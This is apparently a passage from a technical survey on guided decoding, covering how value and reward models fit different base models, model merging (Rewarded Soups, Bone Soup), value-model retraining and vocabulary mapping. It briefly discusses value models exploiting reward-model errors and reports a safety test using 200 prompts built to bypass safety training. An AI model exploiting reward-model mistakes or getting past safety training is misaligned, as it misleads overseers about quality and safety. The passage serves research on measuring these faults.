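With C = 100 and a mean squared error of 0.01, the shortfall is 0.25, and more computation cannot remove it. This is because a reward model could be wrong by 1 on the best 1 percent of responses and exactly right on the rest. Its mean squared error would be 0.01, so it would look accurate in a test on ordinary responses, but it would be useless for recognising the ones the developer wants. This is a worst case, and real errors may be spread more evenly. A value model trained on the same reward has the same problem.

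Both quantities in the formula depend on the base model. A new base model changes how often good responses are generated and on which text the reward model's errors matter. Fit therefore depends on the base model, the reward model and the goal together, which makes the compatibility claim more precise.

Huang and colleagues also show how to tell missing candidates from a faulty reward. Best-of-N has a second source of loss that can grow with √(N × mean squared error), because a larger sample is more likely to include a response that the reward model badly overrates. On GSM8K, with the open reward model OASST, accuracy rose and then fell as N increased, although the reward model's scores were high. If the scores hardly rise as N increases, the base model is probably not producing better candidates. If they keep rising while a trusted measure of quality falls, the reward is faulty.

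### Values learned from another model's continuations

A value depends on who writes the rest of the response. Suppose a value model gives two openings values of 0.9 and 0.5, which are correct for the model that wrote its training data. The present base model handles the first opening badly and earns only 0.2 after it, but it earns 0.5 after the second. It chooses between them at even odds, and guidance affects only the opening:

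| Guidance at γ = 5 | Probability of first opening | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| Values from the other model | 0.88 | 0.24 |
| Correct values for this base model | 0.18 | 0.45 |

This could happen if the first opening began an ambitious proof that only the stronger model can finish. Testing the value model on its own training distribution would reveal no fault.

A guidance model's error cancels out in the combining rule if it is the same for every candidate at a given point. The fit is worse when the error differs between those candidates, and worst when it changes their ranking.

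In contrast to missing candidates, this fault lowers the true reward as soon as guidance begins, even at a small γ. For weak guidance at a single choice,

change in expected reward ≈ γ × covariance of predicted and actual values

where the covariance is taken over the base model's next-token probabilities. In the example it is −0.03, so weak guidance already does harm. A developer can estimate it by forcing several likely next tokens, letting the base model complete each one many times, and comparing the average rewards with the value model's scores. A positive covariance across most prefixes is a minimum requirement for using the value model with that base model.

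An implicit value model has the same fault when the base model differs from the reference model. Suppose the reference model also chooses each opening half the time, and its responses always earn a reward of 0.9 after the first opening and 0.5 after the second. Tuning with β = 0.2 raises the probability of the first opening to 88 percent, so the ratios of tuned to reference probability are 1.76 for the first opening and 0.24 for the second. After either opening, all the reference model's continuations earn the same reward, so tuning doesn't change their probabilities and the later ratios are 1.

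We can apply these ratios at γ = 1 to the base model that earns 0.2 after the first opening. The small models never wrote that model's weak continuations in training, so the pair has learned nothing about them, and their ratios may also stay near 1. If they do, the base model takes the first opening 88 percent of the time and earns 0.24, as with the explicit value model. If the pair had learned to penalise those continuations, guidance after the opening could recover some of the lost reward.

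Xie and colleagues' system has this kind of mismatch built in. Their implicit value models always use the same fine-tuned model as the reference, while the base model changes with the user's preference weights. They also define the explicit values by a fixed reference model's continuations. Changing the base model to suit each preference may produce better candidates, but it also moves the base model away from the one for which the values are correct. Their results don't separate these two effects.

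### Different vocabularies and score scales

Token-level guidance adds each of the guidance model's scores to the base model's logit at the same position in the vocabulary. If the two vocabularies number their tokens differently, the score for "polite" may be added to an unrelated token. Software will usually report an error when the vocabularies have different sizes, but it can miss a mismatch between vocabularies of the same size.

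When the guidance model and the base model use different token IDs for the same text, the effect resembles adding random noise. Text deteriorates even at low guidance strengths, on both easy and hard prompts, and changing the objective makes little difference. A developer can test for this before generating anything by encoding the same texts with both tokenizers and checking that the token IDs are identical. The special tokens that mark the end of a response need a separate check, because a mismatch there can make replies stop too early or run on.

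A mismatch of scale is easier to repair. Guidance works on the new base model, but only at a different γ. A useful approximation for weak guidance is

KL divergence per token ≈ γ² / 2 × variance of the values

with the variance again taken over the base model's next-token probabilities. If the values have a standard deviation of 0.1, guidance at γ = 5 adds about 0.125 per token, or 25 over a reply of 200 tokens. That is well above 10, the limit that Mudgal and colleagues set for their comparisons because earlier research had found signs of overfitting beyond it.

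The variance depends on the base model as well as the value model. A base model that spreads its probability over more varied tokens might raise the standard deviation to 0.2, and the same γ would then produce about four times the divergence. This could partly explain why explicit token guidance failed on Mistral in Liu and colleagues' experiments, which reused a strength chosen for Llama 2.

Base models should therefore be compared at equal KL divergence rather than at equal γ. If adjusting γ restores the expected trade-off between reward and divergence, only the scale of the values was wrong. Rescaling cannot correct a wrong ranking, so if no positive γ improves the reward, the values are unsuitable.

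### One base model for many preferences

Preference weights also change how far guidance can move a fixed base model. In a system that combines weighted value scores, a user who puts a weight of 0.5 on humour gets only half the humour guidance of a user who puts all the weight on it. The next table shows the share of replies that open with a joke at γ = 5, assuming that a joke raises the humour value by 1 and doesn't affect the other objective:

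| Weight on humour | Base odds of a joke 1 to 1,000 | Base odds of a joke 1 to 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 9% |
| 0.5 | 1.2% | 55% |
| 1 | 13% | 94% |

With the first base model, nearly every user gets a sober reply, so the results vary little. The second base model is also fixed, but it serves users across most of the range. It is less suitable for someone who wants no jokes, since 9 percent of its replies still open with one. A fixed base model therefore limits the results only to the extent that it lacks variety or has habits that the guidance doesn't remove.

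Xie and colleagues tested fixed base models on the trade-off between the faithfulness of Reddit summaries and their general quality. They used three versions of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2: one fine-tuned on good summaries, one tuned for faithfulness and one tuned for general quality. They guided each version with an explicit value model at a range of strengths and plotted the average rewards. Each version's average rewards stayed within a small region of the plot at every strength.

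Xie and colleagues compared these results with those from base models made by Bone Soup, their method for merging tuned models in proportions based on the user's preference weights. The merged base models produced a much wider and better front, and they concluded that it is essential for the base model to change with the preferences.

However, the merged base models traced a wide front without guidance too. The hypervolumes for the same trade-off show how little of the result came from guidance:

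| System | Hypervolume |
|---|---|
| Rewarded Soups, no guidance | 2.048 |
| Bone Soup, no guidance | 2.563 |
| Bone Soup, two explicit value models | 2.582 |
| Bone Soup, one merged explicit value model | 2.501 |
| Bone Soup, two implicit value models | 2.636 |
| Bone Soup, one merged implicit value model | 2.724 |

Rewarded Soups is an earlier method that merges models each tuned for a single reward. Switching from Rewarded Soups to Bone Soup raised hypervolume by 0.515, while adding the best form of guidance to Bone Soup raised it by another 0.161. This comparison shows that the choice of base model matters, but not that a particular guidance model works better with one base model than with another, which is what compatibility means.

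The task was also poorly suited to testing explicit guidance, which barely improved Bone Soup's hypervolume with two value models and reduced it by 2.4 percent with a merged one. If guidance hardly changes the results of a base model built for the user's preferences, it can't be expected to change those of a fixed base model much either. The small clusters may therefore be due to weak values rather than a poor fit. Helpfulness and humour would have been a stronger test because explicit guidance had a much larger effect on that task.

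The curves for fixed and merged base models also differ in what was varied. Xie and colleagues describe guiding the fixed models at a range of strengths, whereas the merged models change with the preference weights. Increasing the strength of one value model moves the output along a single path, so it would not trace a full front even if the fit were perfect. It is unclear from their description whether the preference weights in the guidance also varied for the fixed models.

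A comparison with a half-and-half merge, kept fixed and guided towards each preference in turn, is also missing. It would represent fixed base models more fairly, because two of the three fixed models were specialists, and tuning for a single objective tends to make a model's output less varied. If the merge covered most of the front, developers could avoid preparing a different base model for every user.

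### Testing every base model with every guidance model

A crossed test would measure compatibility directly. It runs every base model with every guidance model, and also runs each base model alone. The invented average rewards below show the two possible patterns:

| | No guidance | Value model 1 | Value model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model X | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Base model Y, if fit doesn't matter | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
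| Base model Y, if fit matters | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.45 |

In the first version of Y, each value model adds the same amount as it does on X. Y is the better base model and value model 2 the better guide, so a developer can choose each separately. In the second version, value model 2 is better on X but harmful on Y. The size of this interaction is the advantage of value model 1 on Y minus its advantage on X:

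(0.65 − 0.45) − (0.50 − 0.55) = 0.25

For the first version of Y, the same calculation gives zero.

A mismatch of scale could look like an interaction between the value model and the base model, so the developer should choose γ separately for each pair on validation data and compare results at equal KL divergence. A single bad training run could produce the same pattern, so the developer should also train each value model more than once. A base model that already scores close to the maximum has little room to improve, so a smaller gain there is weak evidence of poor fit. The evidence is much stronger if different value models work best on different base models.

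The test needs a fairly large set of prompts. If individual rewards have a standard deviation of 0.3, an average over 500 prompts has a standard error of about 0.013. An interaction combines four such averages, so its standard error is about 0.027 if they are independent. An interaction of 0.05 would then be barely detectable. Using the same prompts for every pair usually helps, because differences in prompt difficulty largely cancel out.

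For the summary task, the smallest useful version would run each of the three fixed base models in three ways: unguided, guided by a value model for faithfulness, and guided by a separate value model for general quality. That makes nine conditions. Adding the fixed half-and-half merge as a fourth base model would make twelve, and would also test whether a varied base model can replace one that changes with the preferences.

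Liu and colleagues' AlpacaEval experiments come close to this design, with two sets of guidance models and four base models. Implicit token scores helped more consistently on the Llama 2 models than on the others. But both implicit pairs came from Llama 2, so the experiments can't show whether a pair built on Mistral would have reversed the pattern.

### Evidence that value models can transfer

Mudgal and colleagues tested whether a value model can guide a base model other than the one it was trained on, because a company may replace its base model often and would prefer not to retrain the value model each time. They trained their value models with CD-Q on PaLM 2-XXS, then used the one for reply length with PaLM 2-S and the one for helpfulness and harmlessness with PaLM 2-XS, without retraining either. In both cases, guidance performed about as well as the strongest baseline, best-of-N on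 the new base model.

They also applied the value model for helpfulness and harmlessness to a DPO-tuned version of the base model, although the value model hadn't been trained on that version's outputs. Blockwise guidance still worked, and at higher divergences, guiding the tuned model worked slightly better than guiding the untuned one.

These results show that a value model can work with a base model it wasn't trained for. Similarly, in emulated fine-tuning, a pair of 7-billion-parameter models could usefully steer a 70-billion-parameter one. However, all these transfers were within one model family, where the models probably share a vocabulary and much of their training data.

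The goals may also have been unusually easy to transfer. The length of a reply depends on the base model, but a block that ends the reply will score below one that continues it for almost any base model, so the value model can rank the blocks correctly even if it predicts the wrong length. Similarly, a rude or irrelevant opening is likely to be unhelpful whichever model continues it. Difficult reasoning is different, because a stronger model may succeed with an approach that a weaker one can't complete.

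The experiments also don't include a value model trained for each new base model, so they can't show how much performance is lost in transfer. Comparison with best-of-N is an imperfect substitute. On PaLM 2-XXS, the value model's original base model, guidance for helpfulness and harmlessness fell short of best-of-N, yet guidance with the same value model matched best-of-N on PaLM 2-XS. The value model is unlikely to fit a new base model better than its own. More probably, best-of-N improved results less on PaLM 2-XS, or the difference reflects noise in the win rates. The transferred value model was clearly useful, but a retrained one might have done better.

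Mudgal and colleagues tested the DPO-tuned model with blockwise guidance. They don't specify whether guidance acted on tokens or blocks in the other two transfers, so those results are weak evidence that a token-level system can be moved to a new base model.

### How small errors build up over a long response

Even a nearly correct value model can distort long responses, because token-level guidance repeats the model's errors at every step. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* shows this with the three-letter example. The scores in this example are already exponentiated, so they multiply the base probabilities directly. If the value model correctly rules out *c* but overrates every string that ends in *a* by 10 percent, guidance chooses *a* 52.4 percent of the time at each step instead of 50 percent.

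In a string of 100 letters, this bias adds about two a's to the expected 50, which is hard to see because the number normally varies by about five. In a string of 10,000 letters, it adds 238 to the expected 5,000, where the normal variation is only 50. Almost every response of that length has a number of a's that correct guidance would hardly ever produce. The distortion grows with the size of the error times the square root of the length.

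These responses all still earn the full reward because none contains a c, so a test that measures only the average reward would not detect that the mix of responses is distorted. In a real system, the equivalent might be a stock phrase that appears far too often.

In a second example from the same paper, the value model's errors affect the reward itself. The base model writes zeros and ones with equal probability, and the reward is the share of ones. With correct values, guidance at the chosen strength would produce a one 73 percent of the time. Suppose instead that the value model's scores lag by one token, so that each score depends only on the tokens before the newest one. No score is wrong by more than a factor of two, but every candidate for the next token gets the same score, so guidance has no effect and the reward stays at 0.5.

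Such a lag could arise when the value is hard to infer at one position but obvious shortly afterwards. In the paper's constructed task with this property, ordinary token-level guidance took longer to find a correct response than a method that can backtrack, especially for longer responses. The sign of a lag is a value model that separates good prefixes from bad ones accurately but gives nearly equal scores to competing next tokens.

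Errors don't build up in this way if the scores are the exact values for some goal, even a slightly wrong one. An implicit value model meets this condition when it guides its own reference model at γ = 1, because the products of base probability and ratio are then the tuned model's probabilities, which add up to one after every prefix.

With a different base model, the products need not add up to one. In the earlier film example, they came to 0.935. The combining rule divides by that total, Z, at every token, so the guided probability of a complete response is

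base probability × product of the ratios / product of the Z values

The whole-response rule uses the same divisor for every response, but token-level guidance gives more weight to responses that pass through prefixes with a small Z. If log Z varies independently at each token with a standard deviation of 0.05, its sum over 200 tokens has a standard deviation of 0.7, enough to change a response's relative probability by a factor of two.

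A developer using implicit guidance at γ = 1 can record log Z without running any extra models. Large differences in its sum over each response, for the same prompt, are a sign of poor fit, but the fit can also be poor when the differences are small. In the example with two openings, Z is 1 throughout and guidance still lowers the reward, because the scores are exact values for the wrong goal.

An explicit value model that passes a check on unguided text should also be given the same check on guided text. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* shows that several natural measures of accuracy, including low average error on the base model's own text, aren't enough to guarantee good results with any efficient sampling method. The paper's own guarantee for average errors requires the value model to be accurate on text that the ideally guided system would write. Nobody can sample that text exactly,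 but prefixes from the actual guided system are usually a closer approximation than the base model's output.

### Why choosing between blocks tolerates more misfit

Blockwise guidance limits the damage that a bad value model can do. When the system chooses one of K sampled blocks, no block can become more than K times as likely as under the base model, whatever its score. By contrast, token-level guidance at γ = 5 can change the odds between two tokens by a factor of 148 at each step if values lie between 0 and 1.

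Only the ranking of the candidates affects the choice, so the scale of the scores doesn't matter, and different vocabularies cause little trouble. This fits the results of Liu and colleagues on Mistral, where explicit scores raised the win rate when used to rank blocks but caused a collapse when used to adjust tokens.

Blocks also reduce the number of choices, so a small bias has fewer chances to build up. A 128-token reply requires four choices with blocks of 32 tokens. A score that lags by one token still covers 31 of the 32 tokens in a block.

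Block length is decisive when the values were learned from another model. In the earlier example, the base model earns an average of 0.2 after the first opening and 0.5 after the second, treated here as success rates. The value model still scores the openings 0.9 and 0.5, and the system now draws four candidates. If each block ends just after the opening, the system takes the first opening unless all four candidates use the second. Its expected reward is 0.22, slightly worse than token-level guidance achieved at γ = 5.

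If the block is long enough to contain the outcome, the value model can score what this base model actually wrote, so its misleading forecast no longer matters. As long as it recognises a success, the expected reward rises to 0.82, the chance that at least one of the four candidates succeeds. Blocks of five tokens offer little protection against a misleading forecast when success depends on the next hundred tokens.

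Good candidates can be missing at any block length, since the system can only choose from what the base model samples. If good blocks make up 1 percent of the base model's output, six candidates will include at least one about 6 percent of the time. If they make up one in a million, block selection will almost never find one, and the developer has to change what the base model generates.

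## Repairing a poor fit

The right repair depends on what is wrong. If the values only have the wrong scale for a new base model, choosing a new γ is enough. Other faults call for a change to the base model, the value model, the link between their vocabularies or the search:

| Fault | What to change | Methods |
|---|---|---|
| The base model rarely writes good candidates | Base model | Tuning, merging, switching to another checkpoint |
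| One base model serves very different preferences | Base model | Rewarded Soups, Bone Soup |
| The values describe another model's continuations | Value model | Retraining on guided responses |
| The models have different vocabularies | Link between the models | Vocabulary mapping, byte-level scores, choosing between blocks |
| The values misjudge some prefixes | Search | Longer blocks, beam search, backtracking |

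### Averaging tuned models: Rewarded Soups

The direct way to supply missing candidates is to tune the base model for the objectives, but this takes a separate training run for every balance of preferences. Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, proposed a cheaper substitute. They tune one copy of the same starting model for each reward and then average the weights:

merged weights = λ₁ × weights of model 1 + λ₂ × weights of model 2

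The merging coefficients λ are non-negative and sum to one. A user who weights completeness at 0.7 and factuality at 0.3 can get a 70/30 average of the two models. The developer can instead try several coefficients on validation prompts and keep the best. Averaging works because copies that start from the same pretrained weights stay close together during tuning.

Rame and colleagues tested the method on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, with one reward for the completeness of a summary and another for its factuality. They compared averaging the models from two training runs with training a separate model for each weighting of the rewards. They measured the area between the front and an ideal point, so a lower score is better. Averaging did almost as well as the separate runs on news articles, scoring 0.367 against 0.340, and slightly better on Reddit posts, scoring 1.176 against 1.186.

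### Training on mixed rewards: Bone Soup

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Bone Soups*, the paper that preceded *Merge and Guide*, argue that averaging specialists can miss the best compromise. Their example treats a model as a pair of numbers, (x, y), with two rewards:

reward 1 = −(x − 1)² − (y − 1)²

reward 2 = −(x − 3)² − 4(y + 1)²

The first reward peaks at (1, 1) and the second at (3, −1). A user who cares equally about both wants the highest average reward, which is at (2, −0.6). Averaging the two peaks gives (2, 0), where y is too high. The second reward falls four times as fast as the first when y moves away from its peak, but a plain average weights both peaks equally.

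Suppose instead that training uses two mixtures of the rewards. The mixture with weights of 0.6 and 0.4 peaks at about (1.8, −0.45), and the reverse mixture peaks at about (2.2, −0.71). Their average is very close to the best point:

| Method | Merged point | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible | (2, −0.6) | −2.60 |
| Averaging single-reward solutions | (2, 0) | −3.50 |
| Averaging mixed-reward solutions | (2, −0.58) | −2.60 |

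Bone Soup applies this idea to language models. Each model's training reward gives weight β to one main objective and splits the remaining weight equally among the others. With three objectives and β = 0.6, the first model's weights are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. Each model's weights form one column of a matrix B, which has β on the diagonal and (1 − β)/(n − 1) everywhere else for n objectives.

The system then looks for coefficients that make the mixture of training rewards equal to the user's preference weights. This means solving Bλ = μ, so

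λ = B⁻¹μ

Because each column of B sums to one, the solution has a simple form. If b is the weight that a model's training reward gives to each of its minor objectives, then

λ of a model = (user's weight on its main objective − b) / (β − b)

With two objectives and β = 0.7, a user with weights of 0.7 and 0.3 gets coefficients of 1 and 0, which reproduce the first model as trained. Equal weights give an equal average of the two models. A user who cares only about the first objective gets coefficients of 1.75 and −0.75.

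### Negative coefficients

A negative coefficient places the merged model beyond the first model on the line from the second model through the first. The first model differs from the second mainly in giving more weight to objective 1, so exaggerating the difference should give objective 1 still more weight. Xie and colleagues call this an interpretable extrapolation because the coefficients come from an equation instead of trial and error. However, the reward is not guaranteed to keep improving outside the region between the trained models.

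Negative coefficients are common when β is small. At β = 0.6, a preference weight below 0.4 on either objective produces one, which would affect eight of eleven evenly spaced settings, compared with four at β = 0.8. Large coefficients of opposite sign also magnify random differences between training runs. For a user who cares about only one objective, β = 0.6 gives coefficients of 3 and −2. If each model's weights contain independent errors of the same size, the merged model's error is then about five times as large as in an equal average.

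The two-number example shows the same trade-off without any random error. These are the results for a user with equal preferences and for one who cares only about reward 1:

| Method | Equal preferences | Reward 1 only |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging single-reward solutions | −3.50 | 0 |
| Mixed rewards, β = 0.8 | −2.66 | −0.50 |
| Mixed rewards, β = 0.6 | −2.60 | −0.87 |

A smaller β improves the compromise in the middle but worsens the result at the ends, where the specialist is already optimal. Xie and colleagues choose β from 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 by training each version for a fifth of the usual steps and comparing hypervolumes. By their formula, this takes 60 percent more training than Rewarded Soups, while fixing β in advance takes no extra training.

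Their results suggest that fixing it is usually acceptable. On long answers to questions, with a smaller model called T5-large, every β they tried beat Rewarded Soups:

| Objectives | Rewarded Soups | Bone Soup, range over β |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality and relevance | 0.28 | 0.33–0.35 |
| Completeness and relevance | 0.82 | 0.83–0.89 |
| Factuality and completeness | 0.17 | 0.19–0.21 |

No single β was best for all three pairs. The merging coefficients mattered as well as the training. When Xie and colleagues used the user's preference weights as coefficients instead of solving for λ, the merged mixed-reward model did worse than Rewarded Soups on factuality and completeness and only slightly better on the other two pairs. Bone Soup also beat Rewarded Soups when GPT-4 judged factuality and relevance, so the gain doesn't depend entirely on the reward models used in training.

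### What the theorem proves

Xie and colleagues prove a general result for two rewards. Each reward must be quadratic and have the same curvature in every direction, so that it falls by k × (distance from its peak)². The value of k must differ between the two rewards, and training must find the exact optimum each time. Bone Soup then beats averaging with the user's weights as coefficients whenever the user's weight on the first objective lies between

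(1 − s)/2 and (1 + s)/2, where s = √(2β² − 2β + 1)

At β = 0.6, this range runs from 0.14 to 0.86, and for any β it covers at least 70 percent of the possible preferences. The theorem does not apply to the worked example, because the example's second reward has a different curvature in each direction.

The theorem shows that Bone Soup translates preferences into coefficients more accurately than Rewarded Soups, but not that it makes better models available. When curvature is the same in every direction, the best compromise for any user lies on the straight line between the two peaks. Rewarded Soups can reach every point on that line, so it could find the same model with better coefficients.

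Mixed rewards can produce better models in the worked example, because the best compromise lies off the line. But better merging coefficients alone close about 70 percent of the gap in average reward between −3.50 and −2.60, since the best point on the line, about (2.43, −0.43), has an average reward of −2.86. A developer who already has single-reward models should therefore tune the merging coefficients on validation prompts before training new models.

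### How much of the gain comes before guidance

The full system in *Merge and Guide* uses Bone Soup for the base model and then adds guidance. Its hypervolumes with one explicit value model per objective separate the two steps:

| Objectives | Rewarded Soups | Bone Soup | Bone Soup with guidance | Share of gain before guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful and harmless | 6.053 | 6.873 | 7.175 | 73% |
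| Helpful and humorous | 8.538 | 9.457 | 10.952 | 38% |
| Faithful and good summaries | 2.048 | 2.563 | 2.582 | 96% |

On two of the three tasks, most of the improvement came from changing the base model. On the third, humour, guidance added 1.495 and the new base model added 0.919. A team whose objectives resemble the summary task could therefore stop after merging and avoid running a value model at every token.

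A test of compatibility would also need the scores for Rewarded Soups with guidance, which *Merge and Guide* doesn't report. If guidance raised the Rewarded Soups score for helpfulness and humour by 1.5 points, as it did for Bone Soup, then Bone Soup would be a better base model but no more compatible with the value models. A smaller gain would support the compatibility claim. The models already exist, so the test would require only inference.

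The source of Bone Soup's own gain is also uncertain. After merging, Xie and colleagues apply a further extrapolation:

final weights = merged weights + α × (merged weights − starting weights)

The starting weights are those of the model before reinforcement learning, and α is the value between 0.1 and 0.5 that works best on validation data. This step amplifies the whole effect of tuning by up to half, much as a weaker KL penalty would. It can raise every reward at once, but it moves the model further from the original. The comparison doesn't include a version of Rewarded Soups with the same step, and it doesn't hold KL divergence equal.

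One result suggests that this step matters. Xie and colleagues also trained separate models directly on the weighted rewards for several preference settings. Those models scored slightly below Rewarded Soups on all three tasks, with hypervolumes of 5.841, 8.386 and 2.032. If training on mixed rewards were the main source of Bone Soup's advantage, these models should have shared it. They covered fewer preference settings, which lowers hypervolume somewhat, but probably not enough to explain the whole difference. Adding the extrapolation to Rewarded Soups would settle the question with little extra work.

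Mixed rewards may still help by making training more stable. In the question-answering experiments, a model tuned for factuality alone quickly moved away from its starting point and reached the limit on KL divergence, so training had to stop early. Training on mixed rewards was steadier and produced higher factuality, even though factuality had less weight in the reward. Xie and colleagues suggest that reward models used together correct one another's errors. This would explain why models extrapolated from Bone Soup's pair outperformed the specialists on the specialists' own rewards, which couldn't happen if training always found the exact optimum.

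A merged model runs as fast as a single model, but each balance of preferences needs its own merged weights. Merging suits a product with a few fixed settings or a separate model for each customer. It is less convenient for a service that handles many users with different preferences at once.

### Retraining the value model on guided responses

When a value model's estimates are based on another model's continuations, the remedy is to collect new responses and retrain it. The simplest method samples these responses from the new base model. *Evolutionary Guided Decoding* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) samples from the guided system itself, because guidance leads to prefixes that the base model seldom produces.

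Iterative Value Refinement first trains a value model in the ordinary way, on four of the base model's responses to each prompt. The value model then guides the base model, at a strength of 2, to produce a second set of responses. The reward model scores these as well, and the value model trains on them.

Retraining also reduces the error of the mean-value rule. In the earlier choice between a safe and a risky branch at γ = 5, a value model retrained on guided responses can learn that guidance raises the risky branch's success rate from 30 to 98 percent. The system then takes that branch 92 percent of the time:

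| Values | Probability of risky branch | Expected reward | γ × reward − KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean values under the base model | 0.27 | 0.63 | 2.74 |
| Mean values after one retraining | 0.92 | 0.94 | 3.29 |
| Soft values | 0.79 | 0.88 | 3.36 |

The retrained system overshoots slightly because its values leave out the KL penalty for moving away from the base model. Liu, Li and colleagues also define the optimal value as the expected reward without this penalty. In this example, one round of retraining still recovers most of what the mean-value rule loses.

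For their experiments, they used a 1-billion-parameter value model to guide a 3-billion-parameter model on Reddit summaries and an 8-billion-parameter model on dialogue. The comparison included ARGS, FUDGE and VAS, a method whose training targets combine the final reward with the value model's own later predictions. With beam search over blocks, the average rewards on 300 test prompts were:

| Method | Summaries | Dialogue |
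|---|---|---|
| ARGS | 3.55 | 2.1 |
| FUDGE | 4.05 | about 2.7 |
| VAS | 4.15 | about 2.7 |
| Four responses per prompt, no retraining | 4.25 | 2.8 |
| Four responses per prompt, with retraining | 4.3 | 3.1 |

Retraining added 0.3 on dialogue but only 0.05 on summaries, where the unguided model scored 3.2. A third round on dialogue raised the average only to 3.15. The extra round gives the value model more data, so some of the gain could come from the amount of data rather than from the use of guided responses. This effect is probably small, since sampling five responses per prompt instead of four made little difference.

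The retrained value model's advantage was larger under strong guidance. When Liu, Li and colleagues adjusted probabilities instead of ranking blocks, the other methods' summaries began to deteriorate above a KL divergence of 0.4 per token. At a divergence of 0.8, the retrained model reached a reward of about 3.5, while every other method was below 3.2. This would be expected if the older value models were failing on unfamiliar prefixes.

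The reward in these tests came from the same reward model that supplied the training targets. Retraining on guided responses could teach the value model to exploit that reward model's mistakes, so an independent check is important. With GPT-4 as the judge on dialogue, the retrained system beat the base model in 77.5 percent of comparisons, compared with 64.9 percent for FUDGE and 72.5 percent for a model tuned with DPO. The lead over FUDGE is convincing, but the 5-point lead over DPO is less certain with only 300 prompts. Retraining took an estimated eight times as much computation as training FUDGE and half as much as DPO.

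### Using the retrained value model with other base models

Liu, Li and colleagues also took the value model trained on responses from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and used it on a smaller and a larger one. The average rewards on general instructions were:

| Base model | Unguided | Guided | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | −7.71 | 3.78 | 11.49 |
| 3 billion parameters | 1.56 | 13.34 | 11.78 |
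| 8 billion parameters | 7.67 | 20.42 | 12.75 |

The gains were almost the same for all three, and the guided 3-billion-parameter model scored higher than the unguided 8-billion-parameter one. The conditions favoured transfer, because the models belong to closely related families and the search ranked blocks. Even so, a developer who moves to another size of the same model should test the existing value model before collecting new data.

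A safety experiment in the same paper comes close to the crossed test that compatibility claims need. Liu, Li and colleagues took Llama 3 8B in its standard aligned version and in an uncensored version, trained a value model on the responses of each, and tried every combination on 200 prompts designed to bypass safety training. The figures are the percentages of responses that a safety classifier judged safe:

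| Base model | No guidance | Value model from aligned responses | Value model from uncensored responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned | 92.87 | 96.14 | 97.48 |
| Uncensored | 65.27 | 81.04 | 86.17 |

The aligned model did slightly better with the value model trained on the uncensored model's responses than with the one trained on its own. The difference of 1.34 percentage points is fewer than three prompts out of 200, which is too small to interpret alone. But a poor fit would have made the aligned model do worse with the uncensored model's value model, and there is no sign of that. Liu, Li and colleagues suggest that the uncensored model's responses were more varied. Its value model would have been trained on many unsafe replies as well as safe ones, while the aligned model produced few unsafe replies. For this task, variety in the training data seems to have mattered at least as much as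 matching the base model.

Retraining the guidance model can't add candidates that the base model doesn't propose. The token-level version considers only the base model's 20 most likely tokens, and the block version ranks only the blocks the base model samples. Liu, Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't find good responses outside the base model's typical output.

### Learning a change that carries across models

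Some developers want to add a whole set of skills, such as following instructions, to several base models. Lu, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Transferable Post-training via Inverse Value Learning*, train a separate network to produce the change in logits that tuning would have caused. During training, the system adds this network's output to the logits of a small frozen base model:

final logits = base model's logits + learned change

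Training adjusts the second network until the sum of the two networks' outputs predicts the next token in a set of example conversations. At decoding time, the developer attaches the second network to a different base model. The network learns from demonstrations instead of rewards, so its scores aren't values in the strict sense, although Lu and colleagues call it a value network. The method is similar to emulated fine-tuning, but it needs only one extra model at each token instead of two, one tuned and one untuned.

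The learned change can fit the base model used in training too closely. Suppose that model gives the right token a probability of 50 percent, but matching the demonstrations requires 90 percent. The network learns to multiply the token's odds by nine. On a stronger base model that already gives the token 80 percent, the same change produces 97 percent, which may be overconfident. On a weaker one that gives it 10 percent, the result is only 50 percent.

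Lu and colleagues compared two designs. In the cascade design, the guidance network receives both the text and the base model's predictions, while in the residual design it receives only the text. The cascade design did slightly better on the 1.1-billion-parameter base model used in training, but the residual design did better when the network was transferred to a 7-billion-parameter model. The residual network can also run at the same time as the base model, because it doesn't have to wait for the predictions. A penalty on the total size of the logit changes is also a safeguard, because it discourages the network from making adjustments that help only the base model used in training.

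The network has to be a capable language model itself. When Lu and colleagues replaced it with a single linear layer, the combined system wrote in the style of an assistant but often failed to solve the problem. Its score on MT-Bench, a test of open-ended instructions, was more than three points below that of a fully tuned model. A 7-billion-parameter network with random initial weights was only slightly better, so the network needed to start from pretrained weights.

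Lu and colleagues report that the trained network transferred to larger models in the same family, to a version further trained on code, and to models with different vocabularies. In some cases, it performed nearly as well as full fine-tuning. A team that often replaces its base model could therefore train one network on a small model instead of repeatedly tuning large ones. However, the network adds a capability learned from examples and doesn't provide a separate control for each objective.

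### Linking different vocabularies

Lu and colleagues connect models with different vocabularies by pairing each token in the base model's vocabulary with similar tokens in the network's vocabulary. They measure similarity by edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one string into another. A matrix built from these pairs converts the base model's logits at every step, and the system adds the learned change to the result.

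The method works best when most words are single tokens in both vocabularies. Suppose the base model has a token for "unhappiness", but the guidance network splits the word into "un" and "happiness". By edit distance, "unhappiness" is much closer to "happiness" than to "un". A simple mapping would therefore transfer support for "unhappiness" to "happiness", which has the opposite meaning, instead of to "un", the correct first token.

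Comparing the models byte by byte avoids this error, because both ways of writing the word begin with the same letter. The system first converts each model's token probabilities into probabilities for the next byte, by adding up the probabilities of all the tokens that start with that byte. It can then combine the two sets of probabilities without matching tokens. However, a word takes several decoding steps instead of one or two, and the conversion has to account for the different ways tokens can spell the same text.

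Ranking blocks avoids both conversions, so it is a good first choice for a developer with an explicit value model. Vocabulary mapping is more useful for networks that adjust individual tokens, like that of Lu and colleagues.

### Backtracking

When the values are mostly right but sometimes wrong about a prefix, a different search method can reduce the effect of the errors. Token-level guidance never removes a token, so one bad choice can spoil the whole response even if the value model gives the text a low score soon afterwards. Beam search keeps alternative continuations for a while, and backtracking deletes tokens and generates new ones.

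One way to do this is to treat writing as a random walk between prefixes. At each step, the system can add a token or remove the latest one, with these weights:

weight of adding a token = its base probability × exp(γ × value after it)

weight of removing the latest token = exp(γ × value of the current prefix)

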